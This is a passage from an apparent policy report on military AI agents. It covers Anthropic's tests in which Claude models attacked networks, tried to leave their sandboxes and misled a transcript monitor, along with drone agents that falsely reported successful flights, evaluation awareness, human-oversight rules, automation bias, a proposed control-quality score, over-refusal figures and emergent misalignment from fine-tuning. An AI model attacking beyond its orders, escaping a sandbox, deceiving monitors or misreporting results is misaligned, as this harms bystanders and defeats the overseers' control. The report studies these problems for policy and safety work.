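The model's explanations also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards for misbehavior. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account can be misled in the same way, as the false reports of success from drone-flying models show.

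### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built simulations of these situations and ran eight of its models through them. The first was a hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted limits. The second involved ordinary software work that the model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
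|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models are clearly better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise (left-hand column), Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the differences there mainly reflect how badly Mythos 5 did, not steady progress. The right-hand column does show a trend. Anthropic warns against using these figures to rank the models exactly, because the results depend on how it built the automated tester that ran the simulations. The tester also actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflated the rates of harm in the hacking exercise.

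Mythos 5's training partly explains its behaviour. Anthropic had trained two versions. One version's training included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and stopping. The other's left out those exercises and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more pleasant to work with, and Anthropic released that version. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

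The reason the newer models improved is less clear. In the simulations, they did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they notice the test.

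A model that notices it is being tested may behave worse or better than it would in real use. It may be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody real is present, as Mythos 5 apparently was, but it has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence in either case, but good behaviour remains difficult to interpret.

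### What a military setting shares with the tests

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But by January 2026, the Pentagon's terms for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, so some military users may give the model the kind of task that led to the incidents.

The tests ran without the filters that can stop the public versions of Claude in the middle of an attack. Claude Gov, the military version, also lacks these filters, so in this respect it is closer to the test conditions than the public versions are.

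Armies also mix exercises with reality much more than most users do. Staff train on the same software they use in operations, with invented enemies on real maps. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. An agent that has spent months in exercises might carry that assumption into an operation. An enemy could also encourage the assumption by planting signs of an exercise on its own computers. Anthropic's replays suggest that this could work on some models, since the research model never stopped when the researchers made the real company look fictional.

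For most military purposes, however, whether the target is the right one matters more than whether it is real, because a target the military has approved is supposed to be real. The Opus 4.7 case is therefore the most instructive of the four. The model had a legitimate order, but when it failed to get the secret from its intended target, it found a company with a similar name and attacked it without asking whether the order covered that company. The results would be much worse if a targeting agent confused two buildings or two commanders in this way.

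### What differs

A commander's order normally specifies what is allowed, but none of the four Claude exercises did. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. An order given at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the end. Software that enforces the limits doesn't become less effective in this way. In the drone experiments, the server blocked every command to fly outside the permitted area, regardless of the model's reasoning.

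The models would also differ, and further training can change this kind of conduct a great deal, even within one model family. In a simplified copy of an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, none of the eight public Claude models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that reward cheating attacked in 38% of runs. No public evidence suggests that a military version has had such training. But a developer that trains a model to refuse less and ask fewer questions could weaken its restraint without meaning to, and the history of Mythos 5 is a reason to check for this. The Pentagon's Orchestrator contest asks for software that can change its plan without stopping for new instructions, which gives developers an incentive to train models to ask fewer questions.

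Closed networks would have prevented all of these incidents in the form they took, because an agent on a classified network with no route to the internet can't publish software for the public or write to a stranger. But it can still reach other systems on the same network, which may matter more than a public website. An agent for offensive cyber operations also needs some route to the outside to do its job.

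A chain of command adds people who can refuse to approve an action. The Claude agents worked for hours without hearing from anyone. An officer who had to approve each new target would probably have stopped Opus 4.7 when it named a company as a target that wasn't in its orders. That protection disappears if the agent treats the new target as part of a task the officer has already approved.

### Whether conduct in tests predicts conduct in use

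Payne's results apply most directly to military simulations, where a model would do the same thing as in Payne's games. Anthropic's chief executive has confirmed that defence agencies use Claude for modelling and simulation. If a model plays the enemy, it may escalate readily and never concede anything, and planners may conclude that a compromise is impossible. The results apply less directly when a person asks a model for advice, because the model would not be playing to win. The effect of deadlines is still worth testing in that case, because military staff often work to deadlines.

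The security incidents are good evidence about agents that attack computer networks but weaker evidence about agents that command drones, because a drone orchestrator has a short list of permitted commands and no general access to other computers. Both kinds of agent could treat a limit as an obstacle to get around, but the harness gives the drone agent far fewer ways to do so.

The incidents also show how easily testing can miss a problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it turned up three incidents, or one in 47,000. If a fault appears that rarely, a tester who runs 1,000 trials has about a 98% chance of not seeing it:

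(1 − 1/47,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.98

But when Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Thinking of the right situation to test therefore matters more than the number of trials. A tester who has never worked in a military headquarters will probably miss the situations that matter there.

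None of these studies tested Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or any other model adapted for armed forces, and no well-known public test covers one. Payne used public versions. Anthropic and AISI mostly did too, but they also tested some early or internal models.

The Pentagon could narrow this gap without giving outsiders access to a classified network. Payne's program is public, and Anthropic has released a version of its software for simulated tests, called Petri. Military staff could run both on their own copies of the models and add situations from their own work, such as an order with a deadline or two sites with similar names. They could then publish only how often each model overstepped its orders.

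## Human oversight in the rules and in studies of operators

A chain of command protects against a faulty agent only if someone has to check the agent's targets and can find the mistakes. US rules require less checking than many people, including some officers, think. Experiments suggest that people often miss the mistakes.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of the directive, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

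The directive sets the conditions under which the armed forces may build and use weapons that choose their own targets. It does not require a person to approve each attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". So when Admiral Cooper said that people would always make the final decision in the war with Iran, he was describing his forces' practice, not a requirement of this directive.

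The word "appropriate" leaves much to interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government takes human judgment to mean that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They don't have to control it manually. A commander can therefore exercise that judgment entirely before launch, by choosing an area, a period and a kind of target.

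Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The Pentagon probably kept the wording because it is useful. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first version, pointed out in a commentary for CNAS (2023) that it had been central to the American position at the United Nations. A single fixed standard would also be hard to write for both a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a drone that can circle for an hour. But nobody can use the phrase to work out whether a hurried approval is good enough.

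The directive is more precise about what counts as choosing a target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general, or all tanks of one model, do not. Under this definition, a drone told to hit any propane tank it finds, as in the Zaporizhzhia strike, would be autonomous unless its operator had selected the propane tanks at that station. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and identify possible targets, track them, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire.

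### What the senior review covers

Most autonomous weapons must be approved twice, before formal development and before the military fields them, each time by two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the commander's limits on time and area, that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check that tests included realistic enemy countermeasures and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves.

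| System | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects which vehicles to attack | Required twice |
| Armed drone that attacks only what an operator has selected | Not required |
| Supervised gun that stops missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Not required |
| Unarmed drone that searches for targets | Outside the directive |
| Planning software that is not a weapon system | Outside the directive |
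| Agent that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive |

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can trigger a new review. The Pentagon replaced the model behind Maven within months, and replacing the language model in an autonomous weapon might require another review by the three officials.

Prototypes can get quite far before senior officials have to approve them. Under the directive's definitions, formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, and fielding does not include tests, exercises or experiments. The drone swarms in the Orchestrator contest may therefore fly with live vehicles without that approval.

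The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

It is unclear how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the department had waived the review for those that did. Later statements were more ambiguous.

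### Decision support and the rewrite of 2026

The last two exclusions in the table matter most for language models, because reports from operations describe the models being used at headquarters, not on weapons. If Maven suggests a building, an officer approves it and a missile flies to the coordinates, a person has selected the target. The missile needs no senior review, and the directive doesn't apply to the software unless the software is a weapon system. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to the officer, but they don't require anyone to measure how good the suggestions are before a headquarters starts using them.

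In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues propose closing this gap by changing what triggers oversight. Their test covers a system if it depends on machine learning in a way that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and if it contributes to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy. Advice counts as a contribution, even if a human makes the decision. The test would clearly cover a system that recommends targets, and it might also cover a translation model whose output reaches a targeting team. Three senior officials could not review every such tool, so the proposal would need a lighter procedure for minor ones.

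The Pentagon had an opportunity to address this in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It also emphasizes the chain of command and holds commanders accountable. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", but the phrase may remain in the directive, since the memorandum does not order its removal. A separate provision orders a policy for AI in all national security systems, which could bring decision support under some kind of review.

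A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards there would be if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked how the revision would prevent harm from targeting recommendations, which the 2023 text leaves out. Gallego also argued on military grounds that if a badly tested weapon killed civilians in a host country, the United States could lose its bases there, which would give an enemy a reason to trick the weapon into killing them.

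The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which applies directly to headquarters staff. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state agency relaying a Western news report, the new doctrine says that humans initiate actions under current rules, but that the military may move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Russia has an interest in portraying American forces as reckless, so this account should be checked against the doctrine itself. If it is accurate, the doctrine anticipates a possible move from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop.

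### The UN talks and the US-China statements

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. By August 2026 the talks had produced no binding rules, according to Small Wars Journal. A growing number of countries wanted to negotiate a treaty, while the United States, China and Russia tended to resist one.

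The convention's review conference was scheduled for November 2026. Decisions there require consensus, so any one of those three countries could block an agreement. A new protocol adopted at the conference would enter into force only six months after the twentieth country accepted it, and it would bind only the countries that had accepted it.

Definitions of autonomous weapons are a further obstacle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an influential definition that covers only systems able to expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations. Hardly any weapon in use would meet the definition China proposed in 2018, which requires this ability and also that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

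This difference matters for what Presidents Trump and Xi said about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the most specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

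In November 2024, both governments' accounts of a meeting between President Biden and Xi included a narrower promise that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but doesn't specify when a human must be involved or what that person must do, so both countries could keep it without changing their practices. An American commander who chooses an area and launches an autonomous drone is "involved" in the decision, and under China's 2018 definition, a drone that someone can still switch off is not a banned weapon.

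### What people do with a machine's advice

A rule requiring a person to approve every target would help only if that person sometimes disagreed with the machine for good reasons. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, makes such disagreement less likely.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Horowitz had run the Pentagon office that receives requests for the senior review. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer.

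People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended slightly to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make army staff worse at reviewing its advice than staff with no training. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and trained analysts may behave differently.

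Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a lethal decision in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to identify it as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

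Participants saw the pictures for less than a second, so they were unsure of their own answers and had nothing to check the robot against. Deferring to a confident adviser is not foolish in that position. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who have no time or independent information, but much weaker evidence about an analyst who can open the original satellite image.

Soldiers can also trust automated systems too much. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. An official inquiry found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, which does a similar job but gives its crews a more active part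 in decisions. It concludes that training and organisation influence how far people defer to a machine, so the amount of protection a human in the loop provides varies.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known account of hurried review is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine on Israel's war in Gaza. It describes Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender among the AI systems that armies have deployed. It is a different kind of software from Claude or GPT, but the task of reviewing its suggestions is much the same.

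Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that early in the war, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a suggested target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They did this even though they knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said they had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

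Both sides could be partly right, because an army can require an independent examination and its staff can still do it in 20 seconds. Records of when each suggestion appeared and when someone approved it would settle the matter, but none are public. The US directive would not prevent such quick reviews. It requires a weapon's designers to *allow* human judgment, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

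### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of review can matter. Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers approve all 950 correct ones.

| | Reviewers catch 70% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 35 | 10 |
| Wrong targets approved | 15 | 40 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 1.6% | 4.0% |

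A person approved every target in both columns, so an official could truthfully say in either case that humans made the final decision. But the hurried reviewers approved 25 more wrong targets.

Better software doesn't fully make up for weak review. If developers halved the errors to 25, reviewers who catch 20% would still approve 20 wrong targets, more than the 15 that careful reviewers let through with the worse software. The number approved may be higher than 20, because people tend to look less carefully for errors that they rarely see.

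Adding more hurried reviewers helps slowly. Each one leaves 80% of the remaining errors, so it takes six of them, working independently, to do better than one careful reviewer:

50 × 0.8^6 ≈ 13

In practice they would not be independent. The second reviewer would probably see that the first had approved the target, and all six might rely on the same records. Relying on the same records is a problem even for careful reviewers. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewers also consult, as Central Command officers reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. The reviewers then catch none of those 20 and 70% of the other 30, so they approve 29 wrong targets instead of 15. To catch the 20 database errors, they need a different source of information, such as a recent satellite image, more than they need extra time.

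### When the software plans and adapts

An agent can change its plan after a commander has approved it, whereas a list of targets stays the same while someone checks it. Sahoo (2026) therefore argues in *The Controllability Trap* that asking whether a human is in the loop is too simple, because control can weaken during a mission. Sahoo recommends that the military measure control continuously and restrict the agent as control weakens.

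Sahoo lists six ways to lose control of an agent and proposes a check for each. The last column of the table is an estimate of when each check would slow an operation down.

| How control fails | Proposed check | When it costs time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order | Test it on orders whose intended meaning officers have written down | Before deployment |
| It accepts a correction but barely changes course | Measure how much its behaviour changes | Rarely |
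| It trusts its own evidence over the commander | Make it defer to an explicit override | When they disagree |
| Small steps add up to something irreversible | Give it a budget for such steps | When the budget runs out |
| The commander's picture of it goes out of date | Require regular briefings | At every briefing |
| Several agents start treating each other as threats | Make them report odd behaviour, not react to it | When one behaves oddly |

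Some of these failures have already appeared in tests. Claude Opus 4.7 misread its order and attacked the wrong company. Some models reported failed drone flights as successes, which would have misled a commander. The last failure on the list, in which one compromised agent sets off a chain of suspicion among the others, is more speculative.

Each check produces a number between 0 and 1, and the lowest of the six becomes the "Control Quality Score". The agent works normally when the score is above 0.8. It may take only actions it can undo when the score is below 0.6, and it goes to a safe state, for instance by returning to base, when the score is below 0.2. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, as the geofence did in the drone experiments.

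Sahoo demonstrates the score on an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One of them acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which triggers restrictions on the whole group. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the score is back up to 0.86.

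The drone that carried out only 40% of its order still scores 0.67 for obedience, because Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6. That is above the alert level, so the disobedience alone would not have restricted the drones. They were restricted because of another measure, the gap between what the drones and the commander believed.

The recovery is also doubtful. By minute 28 the drones had used 29% of their budget for irreversible actions, so the score for that budget can't rise above 0.71 unless someone enlarges or refills it. The commander would have to more than double the budget to raise the score to 0.86, and a higher score achieved by relaxing the limit would not show that control had improved.

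These faults are fixable, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating on real systems. The need for a person to read the score is a harder problem, because commanders who defer too readily to a machine's suggestions may defer just as readily to a score indicating that everything is under control. Sahoo suggests that AI could take over routine monitoring to reduce the workload, but a person would then have to judge whether the AI monitor was right.

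### Whether slower control loses battles

An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. In his Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako expects commanders to start seeing removal of the human as a practical necessity, whatever the formal rules require. This objection to human approval is stronger when there is less time to strike the target.

It is strongest in air defence, where a missile may arrive seconds after it is detected. The directive already exempts supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles, provided they fire at objects and not people.

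The argument that armies lack the time to review each target is weak for buildings. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. American exercises with Maven suggested a saving of nearly 2,000 staff, so an army could add 21 reviewers and keep almost all of that saving. The reviewers would also need training and access to independent intelligence, which are harder to supply than time. But most sites in a planned campaign are known long before the first strike, so they can be reviewed then.

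Human approval is difficult to require for attacks on moving targets. A truck at 50 km/h covers more than 8 km in ten minutes, and jamming may prevent the drone from asking anyone for approval. Under Sahoo's rule for briefings, an agent that misses a briefing may take only reversible actions until contact returns, so it could not attack. In Ukraine, where jamming is routine, the rule would stop many of the attacks for which armies want autonomy, and a unit under pressure would probably switch the rule off.

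An enemy could also exploit the checks, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". Because the score equals the lowest of the six measures, lowering any one of them is enough to restrict a whole swarm. Sahoo proposes keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random, which would make them harder to target with false data but would not help against an enemy who jams the radio.

Checks that a commander sets before launch still work when communications are jammed, and they take almost no time during the fight. The directive already requires limits on area and duration, and Sahoo's budget adds a limit on how much the agent may do. In Ukraine, a single order to one of Swarmer's groups can release as many as 50 small bombs. With a budget of ten, the group could release the first ten without delay, but it would have to stop and ask before the eleventh, and return if nobody answered.

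## Arguments about whether military use raises the risk from AI agents

Limits that a commander sets before launch work best when someone has foreseen how the software might fail. Critics of military AI disagree about which failures to expect, with some worried mainly about ordinary mistakes and others about systems that escape control. The Pentagon worries more about moving too slowly. These differences come up in four arguments: that armies will spread one model's flaws across many systems, that they will train away its safeguards, that rivalry between states will cut testing short, and that weapons will make any failure deadlier.

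### Unreliable or out of control

Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now expects mostly ordinary mistakes from military AI. She describes generative AI as "a flawed and inaccurate technology" that makes things up and is often about 50% accurate. In September 2026, in comments for an article on whether AI could kill everyone, she called its low reliability in life-or-death settings a much greater concern, according to the AI Now Institute.

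She also distrusts the more dramatic warnings because they come from AI companies. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts stress "self-beneficial skewed risks", such as an arms race or a Terminator-like machine. Such forecasts can benefit a company by making its product sound powerful. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of the surveillance and targeting that armies already do with AI.

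The 50% figure can't be a general rate, because accuracy depends so much on the task. In the drone experiments, language models were much better at routine missions than at finding a target with a camera.

Anthropic partly agrees with Khlaaf. It says current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but it lets Claude suggest targets if an officer approves them. Khlaaf thinks companies' "red lines" like this one distract from the models' inaccuracy. She has a good point, because people tend to defer to a machine's advice, and the officer can miss a detail the model invented. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons would also no longer apply once models were reliable enough.

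Some researchers worry about a different kind of failure, loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far from its permitted limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the harm. The paper lists seven warning signs, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

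*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that an unreliable system gets safer as it becomes more capable, but a system that has learned the wrong aim may get better at pursuing it. The paper illustrates this with a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

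A targeting model could go wrong in the same way. If every command post in its training exercises had a large antenna, it might learn to identify command posts by their antennas. It would pass any test built from the same exercises, and a more capable version would detect more antennas, including those on hospitals, and mistake the hospitals for command posts.

Khlaaf and CNAS both want evaluators who are independent of the developers. CNAS also wants tests that assume the model is working against its operators, because an evaluator who only counts errors could miss a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested.

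### One fault in many systems

CNAS warns that if one model or model family dominates national security work, any misaligned aim it has could become "a single point of failure". Human analysts make different mistakes and may catch each other's, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, and staff at two headquarters may take the matching answers as confirmation. An enemy who finds a phrase that makes the model overlook a report can also use that phrase against every office that runs the model.

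This could affect targeting because, as IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out, military decision support relies partly on commercial models.

The Pentagon's answer is to use several suppliers. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle as the eighth company with an agreement for classified networks. But if an office uses only ChatGPT, contracts with other suppliers won't help it catch ChatGPT's mistakes. CNAS suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, partly so that they can use one model to check another.

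How much a second model helps depends on how many weaknesses the two share. Suppose each misreads 50 of 1,000 intelligence reports. If their errors are independent, both misread the same report two or three times:

1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5

If half of each model's errors come from a weakness that both have, they misread the same 25 reports for that reason and about one more by chance:

25 + 975 × (25/975)² ≈ 26

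The second model then catches only about half of the first one's errors, even though it comes from another company.

Models from different developers are likely to share some weaknesses, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. CNAS suggests, for example, that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models deployed in defence. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models from other developers had milder forms of the faults in Mythos 5.

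Checks in the harness, such as the geofence in the drone experiments, are another protection, and they work whichever model is running. But it's much harder to write a rule that detects when a summary leaves out an important fact, such as that a barracks is now a school.

The argument about shared flaws is therefore strongest for intelligence and planning, where many staff rely on a few models. It gives little reason to expect a flaw in Claude to also appear in the small vision models on Ukrainian attack drones, though those models could share flaws with each other if they came from the same open-source software.

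The Pentagon's schedule for updating AI models could spread a flaw across the department before the model's developer understands it. In the January strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Hegseth ordered a system for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Anthropic took from July to September to understand how its models had gone wrong in the 2026 break-ins. The 30-day schedule would also deliver repaired models sooner.

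### Training a model to refuse less

The Pentagon sees a model that refuses a lawful order as a danger in itself, which would explain the disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause in OpenAI's draft contract. Hegseth said in a January speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best public evidence for this view. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues wrote it at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might refuse, and the company tested 31 public models on them.

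| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |

In the remaining cases, the models mostly avoided the question or returned nothing. The figures don't mean that GPT-5.2 refuses 95% of all military questions, because the veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. But soldiers may need to understand a terrorist tactic to defend against it, and a model that refuses nearly every such question is useless for that job.

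The worry is that removing a model's refusals may also change it in other ways. FitzGerald and colleagues altered one of their own models until it answered 70% of the military questions instead of 3%, and its accuracy on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. In a version that answered 93% of the questions, accuracy fell by 14%.

The 70% version also scored 13% lower on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, by far its largest drop on any of seven general tests. The model may have lost knowledge or become less inclined to answer truthfully. The researchers did not test it for deception or other broad misbehaviour. They want developers to remove only the refusals that obstruct a mission and keep the other safeguards.

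Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that removing refusals selectively is difficult. They trained two small open-weight models to stop refusing in one area, then measured refusals in six others. The table gives some of the results for the Mistral model.

| Area of the request | Refusals before | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing safety refusals |
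|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |

Training the model to answer cybersecurity requests weakened its refusals on safety but hardly affected those on bias. Training it to answer safety requests weakened refusals in all three areas. Adding examples of proper refusals from the other areas fully restored the cybersecurity refusals, but those on bias recovered only to 56.5%. A developer can limit the side effects this way, but has to test areas it didn't mean to change.

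A model that refuses less is easier to misuse, but it doesn't necessarily pursue aims of its own. The fear that it might comes mainly from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning (extra training) on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security holes. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then included statements that it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world.

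*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. Each model was asked to complete sentences, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

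Stopping the training earlier usually prevented the problem. In five of seven cases, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before it became misaligned. Knowing when to stop requires testing the model's conduct as well as its skill during training. Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters. The models that armies get from the leading companies may be at least that large, so reassuring results from small models may not apply to them.

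Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the effect is as robust as earlier work suggested. They repeatedly trained one model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. A few dozen good examples seemed to repair the model and even protect it from later bad training, but much of this benefit disappeared once they made the good and bad answers about the same length. The result mostly weakens claims that the model is easy to repair, since bad advice still made it misbehave.

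None of these experiments trained a model to refuse less and then tested it for deception or power-seeking. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a hypothetical defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users.

Betley and colleagues trained a comparison model to accept harmful requests. It complied more often than their model trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions. Rao and colleagues found that training a model on bad financial advice made its answers to harmless questions worse but barely changed how it handled harmful ones. Refusing less and becoming hostile therefore seem to be mostly separate changes. This is the best evidence against the simple version of the argument, although no well-known public experiment has tested whether it holds for a large model trained on military data.

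Training a model for military use could also make it misbehave in other settings, even if every training example is appropriate for military use. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models on behaviour that was right in one setting, then tested them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

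An army has good reasons to train a model to keep secrets from people without clearance and to help deceive an enemy. CNAS warns that this behaviour could carry over into situations where nobody has authorised it. A model might then withhold information from its own supervisor, and on a classified network its developer would not see that happen.

### Rivalry, testing and secrecy

Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by law.

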